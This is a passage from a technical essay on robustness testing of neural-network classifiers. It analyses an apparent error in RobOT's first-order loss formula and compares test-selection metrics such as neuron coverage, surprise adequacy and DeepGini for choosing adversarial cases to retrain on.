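The first step is correct. The second assumes that $x'$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the test case, but the budget only keeps it within $\varepsilon$ of the seed. If the test case and $x'$ lie on opposite sides of the seed, they can be up to $2\varepsilon$ apart.

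The repair is to split the move at the seed, as in the L∞ derivation, and apply Cauchy–Schwarz only to the part from $x_0$ to $x'$, whose length really is at most $\varepsilon$. The maximum of that part is $\varepsilon \|g\|_2$, at the point $x_0 + \varepsilon g / \|g\|_2$. The exact result is therefore

$$c(x) = \varepsilon \|g\|_2 - \langle x - x_0, g \rangle$$

Neither *RobOT* nor *TwinFuzz* contains this correction, but it follows directly from RobOT's own definition of FOSC.

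A two-pixel example shows how much the missing term matters. Let the loss be $5 + 3x_1 + 4x_2$, the seed (0, 0) and the budget 1. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, with length 5. Because the loss is linear, the exact FOSC equals the amount the loss can still rise within the budget.

| Test case | Loss | Exact FOSC | RobOT's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, −0.8), lowest loss in the budget | 0 | 10 | 5 |
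| (0, 0), the seed | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (0.3, 0.4), halfway to the maximum | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| (0.6, 0.8), the maximum | 10 | 0 | 5 |

RobOT's score is the same for a perfect attack, no attack, and an attack in exactly the wrong direction. The score is correct only at the seed or when the change from the seed is perpendicular to the gradient. Its relative error is largest for a successful attack, which has moved along the gradient.

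The error can also reverse the order of two cases. Suppose the budget is still 1. Case A has a gradient of length 10 and has already reached its maximum, while case B has a gradient of length 2 and a change perpendicular to it. The exact FOSC is 0 for A and 2 for B, so A is the better-converged attack. RobOT's scores are 10 for A and 2 for B, so it ranks B as better converged.

To detect networks whose gradients mislead attackers, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Slope*, calculated the predicted rise in loss from one more step. For an L2 step of length $\eta$ from the current point, the predicted rise is $\eta \|g\|_2$. RobOT's score, $\varepsilon \|g\|_2$, is the same expression with $\eta = \varepsilon$. It predicts the rise in loss from moving a further $\varepsilon$, the full budget, from the test case, even if that step leaves the permitted region. Since $\varepsilon$ is the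 same for all cases in a set, the score ranks them by gradient length, which measures how steep the loss is at each case.

The error's effect on RobOT's results is harder to determine. Jingyi Wang and colleagues present both formulas but label the values in their experiments only as FOL. One of their results fits the exact formula better. On CIFAR-10, PGD examples had much smaller FOL values than FGSM examples, which they attribute to PGD's better convergence. The exact formula would produce that difference because its value falls as an attack nears its maximum. Gradient length alone would produce it only if the loss happened to be flatter where PGD stops.

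The L∞ formula is the right one for FGSM and PGD with sign steps, because an image perturbed by the full L∞ radius usually lies far outside the L2 ball of the same radius.

In TwinFuzz, Dai and colleagues use $\varepsilon \|g\|_2$ without subtracting the second term, $\langle x - x_0, g \rangle$. In QuoTe, the journal extension of RobOT, Chen and colleagues again present their metric as a measure of both a test case's value and convergence. Measuring convergence requires the second term, so anyone who reuses code from these projects should check whether the code subtracts it. Adding it takes one line, since the seed and the gradient are already in memory.

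They should also check which function the code differentiates. The 2019 paper writes the gradient as $\nabla_x f$, where $f$ is the loss. RobOT keeps this notation but elsewhere uses $f$ for the network, so someone who followed its formula literally would differentiate the network instead of the loss.

### Low scores where the network is confident

Even the exact FOSC can be close to zero for a test case with a very low loss. With cross-entropy, the gradient nearly vanishes when the network is confidently right, because raising the correct label's probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 hardly changes the loss. The linear estimate then predicts almost no increase in loss, although a larger change to the input might fool the network.

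A linear classifier with two labels is enough to show this. It computes a number $z$ for each image and gives the correct label a probability of $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Suppose moving the image a distance of 1 in the worst direction lowers $z$ by 10, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss has length $10(1 - p)$. The seed has $p = 0.999$, and we move it in the worst direction with an L2 budget of 1.

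| Share of the budget used | Probability of the correct label | Loss | RobOT's score | Exact FOSC | Real rise still available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.14 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.14 | 1.29 | 0.65 | 3.00 |
| 100% | 0.04 | 3.14 | 9.57 | 0 | 0 |

At the seed, before any attack, both scores are 0.01, a value that would normally indicate an almost perfect attack, even though the loss could still rise from 0.001 to 3.14. RobOT's score then increases as the attack gets stronger, so a ranking from low to high puts the seed first and the real maximum last. The exact FOSC scores the maximum correctly but not the seed.

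This problem may not have appeared in the CIFAR-10 experiment because adversarial training tends to make networks less confident and their loss less steep. If the same classifier started at $p = 0.6$ and $z$ fell by only 2 over the whole budget, the exact FOSC would be 0.80 at the seed, 0.64 halfway and 0 at the end. It would fall steadily, as it did in the experiment.

Pintor and colleagues provide some evidence from real networks. Their Slope metric divides the predicted rise in loss after one step by the actual rise, so a value of 1 means the linear estimate was exact. For the images they plotted, Slope was 1.19 for a network with adversarial training and 0.26 for one with ordinary training, where the loss rose almost four times as much as the gradient predicted. These values come from single images and from networks with different architectures, so they are only weak evidence. They suggest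 that a first-order score is least accurate at the start of RobOT's loop, when the network has had only ordinary training.

The simplest safeguard is to discard every case that the network still classifies correctly before ranking the rest. In the example, the network starts to make mistakes after 69% of the budget. The exact FOSC is 1.55 at that point, rises slightly to 1.61 and then falls to zero, so it ranks the failures almost correctly.

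Another option is to divide the exact FOSC by $\varepsilon \|g\|_2$, which gives the share of the predicted gain that the attack hasn't used yet. In the table, this ratio is 1, 0.5 and 0. It correctly marks the untouched seed as unfinished, however small its gradient is. But an attack can use its whole budget and still fail to fool the network, so the ratio should come after the check for failures. Neither RobOT nor the 2019 paper uses such a ratio, and whether it would select better cases for retraining is an open question.

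Both remedies require an informative gradient. Pintor and colleagues examined a digit classifier trained with defensive distillation, which makes the cross-entropy gradient zero over most of the input space. FOSC would be zero for nearly every case there, even though adversarial examples exist. This is a form of gradient masking. The gradient became useful again when they computed it from the network's raw outputs, before conversion into probabilities.

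Small gradients can also be inaccurate for numerical reasons. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) lists numerical instability near zero among the causes of inaccurate gradients, which make networks look more robust than they are. A case that passes FOL-Fuzz's check for a near-zero score may therefore have either a flat loss or an inaccurately computed gradient.

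### Should the score be low or high?

If the score measures how much the loss could still rise, an engineer should want it to be low. Jingyi Wang and colleagues also say that a smaller value means better convergence and a higher loss. Yet their fuzzer, FOL-Fuzz, adds $\lambda \, \mathrm{FOL}$ to its objective, which pushes the score up. TwinFuzz also maximises the score. When RobOT selects from a finished pool, it takes cases from both ends of the ranking or evenly from the whole range.

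The argument for low FOSC values comes from adversarial training, which aims to train on the worst-case input around each seed. A misclassified test case with an exact FOSC near zero is the best available candidate for that input, as long as the value is near zero because the attack has reached the limit of its perturbation budget, not because the gradient is flat. The CIFAR-10 groups and the difference between PGD and FGSM in RobOT both support this.

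But the best value may also depend on how far training has progressed. Yisen Wang and colleagues replaced PGD with the weaker FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, and the finished network was more robust. PGD also found better-converged examples later in training. Over 35% of them had a FOSC between 0 and 0.1, compared with less than 30% when PGD was used throughout. They concluded that strong examples are unnecessary early in training and can even do harm.

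They then built this into a training schedule. PGD stops perturbing an image once its FOSC falls below a threshold, which decreases linearly to zero. If the threshold starts at 0.5 and reaches zero at epoch 100, it is 0.25 at epoch 50. The first rounds of RobOT's loop may resemble the early stage of this schedule, since the network has not yet been trained on adversarial examples. That would be a reason to include some cases with a higher FOSC at first.

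The argument for high values treats the score as a measure of how steep the loss is. Where the gradient is large, a tiny change to the image changes the loss a lot, which should not happen in a robust network. Dai and colleagues seem to read the score this way, because they once expand FOL as "First-Order Local sensitivity", which describes $\varepsilon \|g\|_2$ better than "first-order loss" does.

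High values also make sense for cross-entropy. In the two-label classifier, the gradient has length $10(1 - p)$, so it always grows as the network becomes more wrong. A search that increases RobOT's score therefore goes all the way from the seed to the worst point in the budget. RobOT's own plots support this, because selecting from both ends of the FOL ranking gave mostly high-loss cases. If a high score meant a low loss, half of that selection should have had a low loss.

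The two arguments conflict only if FOL and FOSC are the same quantity, and without the missing term they are different. FOSC is low at the end of a good attack, but the gradient there can be very large, so an engineer can consistently want both a low FOSC and a large gradient. In the second table, the maximum has an exact FOSC of 0 and the highest RobOT score, 9.57.

The mistake in the L2 formula makes it a better target for a fuzzer than the exact FOSC. A search that maximised the exact FOSC would look for points where much of the gain is still unused. With the linear loss, it would end at (−0.6, −0.8), the point with the lowest loss in the whole budget. With the two-label classifier, it would stop after using about 74% of the budget, at a loss of 0.97 instead of 3.14. RobOT's score gives no direction with the linear loss, but it gives the right direction with the classifier. FOL-Fuzz also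 includes label terms that push towards misclassification, and TwinFuzz includes the cross-entropy loss, which is the zero-order loss. Using the loss here is reasonable because, within one seed's budget, a higher loss does mean a stronger attack.

FOL-Fuzz's check for very low scores fits this reading less well. Few candidates are likely to pass the check, and those that do are probably images the network classifies correctly and with great confidence, so FOL-Fuzz keeps them for further mutation but does not save them as test cases.

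TwinFuzz provides the only retraining result in which maximising FOL was the whole objective. Dai and colleagues removed the entropy and cross-entropy terms but kept the filters and the adversarial seeds. After retraining, average robust accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points to 49.2% under DeepFool, by about 3 points to 51.4% under BIM, and by about 6 points to 51.7% under MIM, a version of BIM with momentum. Maximising FOL therefore did no visible harm, but some of the gain may come from the seeds or the extra training. Dai and colleagues did not test the method with only FOL removed, so FOL's contribution to the full method is unknown.

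A fairly simple experiment could test the direction of the score. An experimenter would generate one pool of misclassified cases and draw four sets of equal size from it: those with the lowest exact FOSC, those with the longest gradients, those with the highest loss, and a random set. They would then retrain the same network on each set and compare robust accuracy. RobOT's experiments are similar, but none of their selections takes cases from only one end of the ranking. Results from the high-loss set would also show whether Jingyi Wang and colleagues were right to reject zero-order loss.

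## Scoring by coverage, uncertainty or estimated training effect

Loss measures how badly a network handles a test case, and gradient length measures how steep the loss is there. Before RobOT, software engineers used other scores that don't require the correct label. Coverage scores count the neurons a case activates, surprise scores compare its activations with those of the training data, and uncertainty scores measure how uncertain the network's output is. A more direct score, which does require the label, estimates how a training step on the case would change the network's robustness.

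### Neuron coverage and surprise

Let $N$ be the set of neurons in a network, $f_n(x)$ the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$, and $t$ a threshold. The neuron coverage of a test set $T$ is

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : f_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

In a network of four neurons, if one case activates neurons 1 and 2 and another activates neurons 2 and 3, each covers 50% of the neurons and together they cover 75%.

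Neuron coverage is based on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests execute. Tests can't reveal a bug in a line they never run, and defenders of neuron coverage make a similar argument about neurons that never fire. They also expect a set of cases with high coverage to be more varied.

One practical difficulty is that coverage stops rising after the first few images, so it can't be used to rank the rest. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, measured coverage on 10,000 test images for a LeNet-5 with 258 neurons. With a threshold of 0, a single image activated every neuron. With a threshold of 0.75, 22 images reached 84% coverage, and the other 9,978 added nothing.

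Finer coverage measures need more images to reach their maximum. K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides each neuron's range of outputs during training into $k$ sections and counts the sections that the test set reaches. With $k = 1000$, LeNet-5 has 258,000 sections. Feng and colleagues ordered the images by repeatedly picking the one that reached the most new sections. They needed 8,814 images to reach the maximum coverage of 63%, and the ordering took more than nine hours.

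Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2019) proposed surprise adequacy, which measures how unlike the training data an input is. They compare activations instead of pixels. The likelihood-based version, LSA, fits a smooth density $\hat{f}$ to the activations $a(x)$ of the training inputs and scores a new input by $-\log \hat{f}(a(x))$. The distance-based version, DSA, uses two distances:

$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{d_1}{d_2}$$

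Here $d_1$ is the distance from the new input to the nearest training input of the class that the network predicts, and $d_2$ is the distance from that training input to the nearest one of any other class. The score is 0.5 if $d_1$ is 3 and $d_2$ is 6, and 1.5 if $d_1$ is 6 and $d_2$ is 4. In the second case, the new input is further from its predicted class than that training input is from any other class. Surprise coverage divides the range of scores into equal buckets and counts how many a test set fills, so a set needs both mildly and very surprising inputs to score well.

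### Does higher coverage go with robustness?

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Dong, Liu and colleagues, including Jingyi Wang, later the first author of *RobOT*, used 100 networks to test the assumption that coverage and robustness are correlated. They trained 25 networks from four families on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, then attacked each one with FGSM and two slower methods, JSMA and C&W. JSMA changes a few influential pixels, and C&W looks for small changes that produce confident errors. They retrained each network three times, once on the cases from each attack, which produced the other 75 networks.

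For every network they computed eight coverage and surprise measures and two robustness measures. One robustness measure was the CLEVER score, an estimate of the smallest input change that can alter the network's label. The other was the global Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much the output can change for a given change in the input.

They compared the measures using Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between neuron coverage and CLEVER, τ ranged from −0.16 to −0.29. Ignoring ties, this means the network with higher coverage had the lower CLEVER score in about 58% to 65% of pairs. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Only one coverage measure correlated positively with CLEVER, weakly and only on CIFAR-10. It counts neurons pushed above their highest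 output in training.

This is weaker evidence against coverage than it seems, because Dong and colleagues used the same test images for every network. Their correlation shows that networks in which more neurons fire are no more robust. An engineer choosing test cases needs to compare possible test sets for a single network, which this correlation does not do.

Their other analysis is closer to the engineer's problem. For each retrained network, they computed how much the adversarial cases had raised the test set's coverage and how much robustness had changed. They found no significant correlation for any measure, apart from one negative correlation on CIFAR-10. But they had only 42 data points for the digits and 33 for CIFAR-10, so τ had to be above roughly 0.21 and 0.24 respectively to be significant, and they could easily have missed a weak benefit. The points also mix different architectures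 and attacks. Even so, a strong effect would probably have shown up.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) varied coverage directly by adding a term to existing attacks that rewards activating more neurons. They then compared the resulting test sets. Sets with higher coverage revealed fewer failures, contained images that looked less natural, and produced wrong predictions biased toward particular labels. This is a better design for judging test sets, but it does not measure what a network gains from retraining on the failures found.

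### DeepGini and confident errors

Feng and colleagues built DeepGini for engineers who have far more inputs than they can afford to label. If the network gives label $i$ a probability of $p_i$, the score is

$$\xi(x) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

DeepGini scores an input by the chance that two labels drawn at random from the network's output probabilities will differ. The score is 0 when the network is certain and can reach 0.9 with ten labels. Engineers label the highest-scoring inputs first because they assume the network is more likely to be wrong when it is uncertain. DeepGini ranked 10,000 digits in under half a second.

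Suppose that the second of two labels is correct. An output of (0.5, 0.5) has a DeepGini score of 0.5 and a loss of about 0.7. An output of (0.99, 0.01) has a score of about 0.02 and a loss of about 4.6. DeepGini therefore ranks the undecided case far above the confident error, while loss ranks the confident error higher. The second output would still score about 0.02 if the first label were correct, so DeepGini cannot distinguish a confident error from a confident correct prediction. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail in this way.

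Strong attacks often produce confident errors. In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared how well 22 existing methods put failures first, on unchanged test sets and on sets in which half the inputs were adversarial. They measured this by the average percentage of fault detection, which is about 50 for a random order and higher when failures come early. The coverage method shown here ranks each input by how many neurons it activates.

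| Test set | DeepGini, unchanged | DeepGini, half adversarial | Coverage, unchanged | Coverage, half adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | 83.7 | 51.6 | 31.9 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2 | 49.6 | 46.2 | 54.9 |
| House numbers | 88.7 | 50.3 | 67.0 | 69.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | 86.9 | 84.3 | 67.9 | 67.1 |
| News articles | 85.1 | 75.8 | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 90.7 | 82.7 | 28.1 | 25.4 |

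On three of the four image sets, DeepGini did no better than a random order once half the inputs were adversarial. It still beat random order on ImageNet-100, possibly because the attacks on that network produced less confident errors. Coverage did best of all methods on the adversarial house-number images, and Li and colleagues suggest that the perturbations happened to activate neurons that seldom fire. But coverage did much worse than random order on unchanged clothing images, so nobody could rely on it without knowing what the test set contained.

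Li and colleagues propose a score that also detects confident errors. It combines the network's uncertainty between two classes with a measure of how rare the input is among training examples of the predicted class. Both parts use the nearest training examples in the network's internal representation. On the same three adversarial image sets, its results were 66.8, 55.6 and 65.8. They tested it only for finding failures, not for choosing retraining cases.

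RobOT's loop finds failures easily because each generated case inherits its seed's label, and one prediction per case is enough to tell whether the network gets it wrong. An engineer still needs to know which failures to train on, and in particular whether training on low-confidence failures improves the network more than training on high-confidence ones.

Feng and colleagues compared retraining on cases selected by DeepGini with retraining on cases selected by coverage or surprise. They generated adversarial cases with four attacks, kept only those that the original network got wrong, and split them into two halves. They added the top 10% of one half, as ranked by each method, to the training data, retrained the network, and measured its accuracy on the other half. Over eight pairings of dataset and network, accuracy averaged 96% with DeepGini and 83% to 85% with coverage or surprise. The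 gap was widest for a large network on house numbers, at 97% against 67% to 80%.

Since every candidate was a failure, DeepGini's advantage can't have come from finding more of them. But the comparison didn't include random selection, and elsewhere in the paper Feng and colleagues found that random order beat some coverage methods at finding failures. They also mention no rule for keeping the four altered versions of one seed in the same half, so a network could have trained on one version of a digit and been tested on another. Both halves came from attacks on the original network, so the test measures how well the retrained network recognises attacks of a kind it has already seen. A new attack on the retrained network might give a very different result.

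### Finding failures and improving the network

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) compares 15 selection methods on two separate aims, finding failures and improving accuracy through retraining. Each method chose 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs from test sets of digits, film reviews, Android apps and driving images. Some sets were ordinary, and in others half the inputs were adversarial, corrupted or from a different source. The researchers counted the failures among the chosen inputs, retrained on them, and measured the change in accuracy on the remaining inputs.

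DSA was by far the best at finding failures in the 22 classification settings. Out of an average of 125 inputs, it picked 105 that the network got wrong, while DeepGini picked 59. Yet retraining on DSA's choices lowered accuracy by an average of 0.28 percentage points, the worst result of any method. Retraining on DeepGini's choices raised accuracy by 3.59 points, and KMNC's choices gave the best result, a gain of 4.37 points.

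Two of the malware settings account for much of DSA's poor average. In both, the apps came from later years than the training data, at least 96% of the inputs DSA chose were failures, and accuracy fell by 23 and 28 points. Zhang and colleagues retrained the malware detectors on the chosen inputs alone, because this had worked better on average for those detectors than adding the inputs to the old training data. A network retrained almost entirely on its own errors may well start to misclassify inputs it used to get right. Over the other 20 settings, DSA's average would be a gain of about 2.2 points, still well below DeepGini's 3.9.

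Random choice did surprisingly well, producing a larger gain than DeepGini in at least 15 of the 22 classification settings. On the half-adversarial digit set, where retraining could help most, random choice raised accuracy by 38.3 points, compared with 37.4 for KMNC and 36.0 for entropy, which is closely related to DeepGini.

This comparison gives the strongest evidence for coverage. Over all 30 settings, including the steering tasks to which DeepGini does not apply, random choice gained 4.04 points on average, KMNC 4.29, plain neuron coverage 4.39, and LSA 4.46. These advantages over random choice are less than half a point and may not hold for larger sets. When Zhang and colleagues chose 500 to 1,000 film reviews, random choice gained 4.5 points and DeepGini 3.4, while both kinds of neuron coverage lost slightly. The largest gain, 4.9 points, came from a method that does not use the tested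 network and picks inputs with widely differing features. RobOT's retraining sets contain thousands of cases, so this test with larger sets is probably the better guide, although it covers only one network and one dataset.

In 2022, Hu and colleagues studied retraining under three kinds of distribution shift and proposed distribution-aware test selection, which uses DeepGini for inputs that resemble the training data and selects at random from the rest. In Zhang and colleagues' classification settings, it gained 4.01 points, 0.42 more than DeepGini alone. This suggests that uncertainty is a poor basis for selecting inputs unlike the training data, as adversarial cases usually are.

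Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, tested selection on adversarial cases only. Their method trains a small network to imitate the tested one, makes many slightly damaged copies of the imitation, and prioritizes cases where the damage often changes the output. They used FGSM and JSMA against two networks on each of two datasets and set aside 10% of the cases for evaluation. For each of the eight combinations of attack, network and dataset, they ran three variants of their method and had every competing method select the same number of cases. The averages and counts below come from the 24 reported results.

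| Selection by | Average gain in accuracy (points) | Better than random | Accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.9 | 18 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Random choice | 11.7 | – | 1 of 24 |
| Learning-based testing | 8.8 | 16 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| DeepGini | 3.7 | 8 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DSA | 0.8 | 2 of 24 | 6 of 24 |

Rahman and Eisty's method beat random choice in two-thirds of the comparisons, but its average was lower because of three large losses, of 10, 21 and 28 points, on one digit classifier. They nevertheless conclude that it gives consistently higher gains than its rivals. DeepGini's worst result was a loss of 32 points.

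The 24 comparisons are not independent, since each pairing appears three times. Rahman and Eisty also report failure-finding rates as high as 1.06 for a measure that cannot exceed 1, so their tables contain some errors. Still, the order agrees with Zhang and colleagues' main results: coverage first, slightly ahead of random choice, then DeepGini, then DSA.

A likely reason is the variety of the cases selected. DeepGini and DSA give similar scores to similar inputs, so their top-ranked cases may nearly all be alike. Random choice roughly preserves the mixture in the pool, and coverage favours cases that differ from those already chosen. This would also explain how coverage can help a little with selection even though Dong and colleagues found no link between coverage and robustness. But neither Zhang and colleagues nor Rahman and Eisty ran new attacks on the retrained networks, so their gains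 are in accuracy on stored inputs, not in robust accuracy as RobOT measures it.

### Estimating the effect of one training step

The scores so far describe only the test case or the network's reaction to it. A little calculus lets a score also account for the inputs on which the engineer wants the network to improve.

Let $R(\theta)$ be the robust validation loss, the average loss on validation images after an attack such as PGD has changed them. Let $v = \nabla_\theta R$ be its gradient and $g = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y)$ the gradient of the loss on a test case. Both are taken over the network's weights, whereas first-order loss uses the gradient over the pixels. One training step on the case with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights to

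$$\theta' = \theta - \eta g$$

For a small step, the change in any smooth function is roughly the inner product of its gradient and the step, so

$$R(\theta') \approx R(\theta) + \langle v, \theta' - \theta \rangle = R(\theta) - \eta \langle v, g \rangle$$

The fall in robust validation loss is therefore about $\eta \langle v, g \rangle$. A case is useful if its gradient points in roughly the same direction as the validation gradient, useless if the two are at right angles, and harmful if they point in opposing directions.

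The attacked validation images also depend on the weights, because PGD would find different images after the step. Under the same ideal conditions as in adversarial training, Danskin's theorem justifies holding the attacked images fixed while computing $v$.

A classifier with two weights, $w = (0, 1)$, shows how far this estimate can differ from the other scores. All inputs in the example have the same correct label, and the classifier gives that label a probability of $p = 1/(1 + e^{-w \cdot x})$ for an input $x$. The gradient with respect to the weights is $-(1-p)x$. The only attacked validation input is (1, 0), for which $p = 0.5$, so $v = (-0.5, 0)$. The table shows four possible test cases, with a learning rate of 0.1.

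| Test case | Loss | Length of pixel gradient | DeepGini | Weight gradient $g$ | Estimated fall in validation loss | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0, −4) | 4.02 | 0.98 | 0.04 | (0, 3.93) | 0 | 0 |
| B: (2, 0.5) | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.47 | (−0.76, −0.19) | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| C: (−1, −2) | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.21 | (0.88, 1.76) | −0.044 | −0.045 |
| D: (−2, 0) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | (1, 0) | −0.050 | −0.051 |

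Case A has the highest loss and the longest pixel gradient, so both zero-order loss and RobOT's score rank it first. Training on A doesn't help with the validation input, because it changes only the second weight and the prediction for that input depends only on the first. DeepGini ranks D first, and training on D does the most harm. The only useful case is B, which the classifier already gets right. RobOT's score ranks B last, and keeping only failures would discard it.

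The example is deliberately extreme. In a real network with many thousands of weights, failures under the same attack probably have much in common, and training on high-loss cases will often help. But the size of a loss or gradient does not show the gradient's direction, and a case with a large gradient in the wrong direction does more damage than one with a small gradient. A wrongly labelled case can easily have such a large, harmful gradient, because training on it pushes the network away from the correct answer on similar validation inputs.

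The estimate takes more computation than DeepGini but much less than retraining. The longest fixed step is the attack on the validation images. At the speed Pei and colleagues reported for VGG-16, a 20-step attack on 1,000 images would take about 40 minutes. Each test case then needs one weight gradient and one inner product, so 1,000 cases would take roughly two minutes more. The engineer would have to repeat all of this when the network has changed enough to make the gradients outdated.

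That happens quickly in RobOT's loop, which retrains for at least ten epochs on each batch of cases. The estimate also ignores overlap between similar cases, so two copies of one image appear twice as useful as one. Recomputing the scores after each small group of cases would correct for this but would take more computation.

Influence functions, which *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* applied to neural networks, aim to estimate the effect of full retraining. With $n$ training examples, the estimated fall in validation loss from adding one case is

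$$\frac{1}{n} \, v^\top H^{-1} g$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes how the other training data would make the weights adjust after the new case moves them. This adjustment can change whether a case appears helpful. Suppose that, in the example above, $H$ has 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Then $v^\top H^{-1} g$ for case A is about 1.3 instead of 0. Case A lowers the second weight, and the rest of the training data raise the first weight to compensate, which helps with the validation input.

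The Hessian has one row and one column for every weight. For a version of LeNet-5 with 89,698 weights, it would contain about eight billion numbers and take 32 gigabytes at four bytes each. Programs therefore don't store it, but approximate $H^{-1}v$ once for the whole validation set, using products of the Hessian with single vectors. They then take one inner product per case.

The formula assumes that the network starts at a minimum of its training loss and that the curvature there still applies after retraining. Both assumptions are doubtful when an engineer adds thousands of adversarial cases to a network that has had only ordinary training. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Rahman and Eisty included influence functions or the one-step estimate in their comparisons, so their results don't show whether either method would select better cases than random choice.

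## Choosing test cases and retraining on them

Test cases are scored individually, but a network trains on many of them together. The engineer still has to decide which parts of the ranking to use, how many cases to add to the original data, and how long to retrain. Neither of RobOT's selection rules makes the obvious choice of taking only the highest-scoring cases.

### RobOT's two selection rules

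Jingyi Wang and colleagues sort the generated cases by first-order loss (FOL) and choose $n$ of them. Their bi-end strategy takes $n/2$ cases from each end of the list to mix strong attacks with weak ones. Their k-multisection strategy splits the interval between the lowest and highest scores into $k$ equal-width ranges and draws $n/k$ cases at random from each.

Suppose ten cases have scores of 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 1.6 and 2.0, and the engineer wants four. Bi-end takes 1.6 and 2.0 from the top, and 0 and one of the two 0.1s from the bottom. With $k = 4$, the ranges for k-multisection are each 0.5 wide:

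| Range | Scores in the range | Cases drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.5, 0.9 | 1 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | none | 0 |
| 1.5 to 2.0 | 1.6, 2.0 | 1 |

The third range is empty, so k-multisection returns three cases instead of four. RobOT's pseudocode has no step for an empty range. The easiest fix is to draw the missing case at random from the remaining seven.

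A single extreme score causes more trouble. If the highest score were 20 instead of 2.0, each range would be 5 wide and nine of the ten cases would fall into the first, so the rule would return only two cases. In a large pool, an engineer can avoid this by setting the upper limit at, say, the 99th percentile and putting all higher scores in the last range.

K-multisection also favours rare scores. In the example, the case scoring 1.6 has a 50% chance of being selected and a case scoring 0.2 has about 17%, whereas a random draw of four would give every case 40%. This helps if the rare scores come from unusual failures, but hurts if they come from mislabelled images.

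Jingyi Wang and colleagues plotted the losses of the chosen cases. K-multisection spread its choices evenly over the range of losses, while DeepGini, the comparison method, often chose cases with low loss. Wang and colleagues attribute the better retraining results of their rules to higher and more varied losses. But they didn't compare their rules with random choice, which did better than DeepGini in most of Zhang and colleagues' tests. Doing better than DeepGini therefore doesn't show that choosing cases by FOL works better than choosing them at random.

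### Why good cases can be redundant

Two test cases can each be useful alone but redundant together. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label whenever $w \cdot x$ is positive, and its weights are $w = (-0.5, -0.4)$. It fails on $A = (2, 0)$, an exact copy of $A$, and $B = (0, 2)$. The loss is 1.31 for $A$ and its copy and 1.17 for $B$, so choosing the two cases with the highest loss selects $A$ and its copy and leaves out $B$.

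One training step on that pair, with a learning rate of 0.5, changes the weights to about (0.96, −0.4). The classifier now gets A and its copy right, but it is as wrong about B as before. The same step on A and B changes the weights to about (0.23, 0.29), and the classifier gets all three right.

Near-copies behave much like exact copies. Their weight gradients are almost equal, so training on one has most of the effect of training on the other.

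Neither of RobOT's rules prevents the selection from filling with near-copies, because both use only the score. Near-copies have nearly the same score, so they are next to each other in the ranking, and bi-end selects them all if they are close to one end. On one digit classifier, ADAPT produced roughly 730 cases for each distinct failure, so a few failures could fill the whole selection. K-multisection reduces the problem by drawing at random within each score range, but a failure with 700 copies is still far more likely to appear than one with a single case.

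An engineer can group the cases by seed and wrong label, keep one or two from each group, and then apply a selection rule. This needs no extra gradients, but it won't catch similar failures from different seeds, such as two photographs of the same car. To deal with those, the engineer can choose a small batch, retrain on it, and score the remaining cases again, since the network will have a low loss on cases similar to those it has just learned.

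In active learning, a program usually chooses inputs in rounds like this, each time selecting those that would be most useful to label. *Robust Active Learning* (2021) describes retraining on selected tests as single-stage active learning, and argues that selection methods from active learning therefore also suit retraining.

### The retraining step

In their selection experiments, Jingyi Wang and colleagues add 1% to 10% of the generated cases to the original training data. They then continue training from the existing weights for 10 more epochs, or 40 for CIFAR-10.

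Suppose the pool contains one FGSM case and one PGD case for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Adding 10% of the pool to the training set adds 10,000 cases, which make up one-sixth of the enlarged set, so a batch of 128 images will contain about 21 of them. At 1%, a batch will contain two or three. Both shares are much smaller than in adversarial training, where Goodfellow and colleagues gave adversarial examples half the weight and Mądry and colleagues trained only on them.

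The original images help the network keep its accuracy on ordinary inputs. But a small share of adversarial cases limits how much they can change the network, and in RobOT's experiments robustness was still rising at 10%. Part of that rise may come from longer training. In the CIFAR-10 example, the number of epochs stays the same, but an epoch with 10,000 added cases has about 18% more training steps than one with 1,000.

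### Stored cases and fresh ones

As the weights change during retraining, a stored case can stop being a failure while other images within the same budget become failures.

A classifier with two weights shows this. It again gives the correct label when $w \cdot x$ is positive. The seed is (0.2, 0.1), the weights are (1, 1), and each pixel may change by up to 0.3. The worst permitted change lowers both pixels by 0.3, which gives the stored case (−0.1, −0.2). Retraining on the seed and the stored case could move the weights to (2, −1.5).

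| Input | $w \cdot x$ before retraining | $w \cdot x$ after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Seed (0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Stored case (−0.1, −0.2) | −0.3 | 0.1 |
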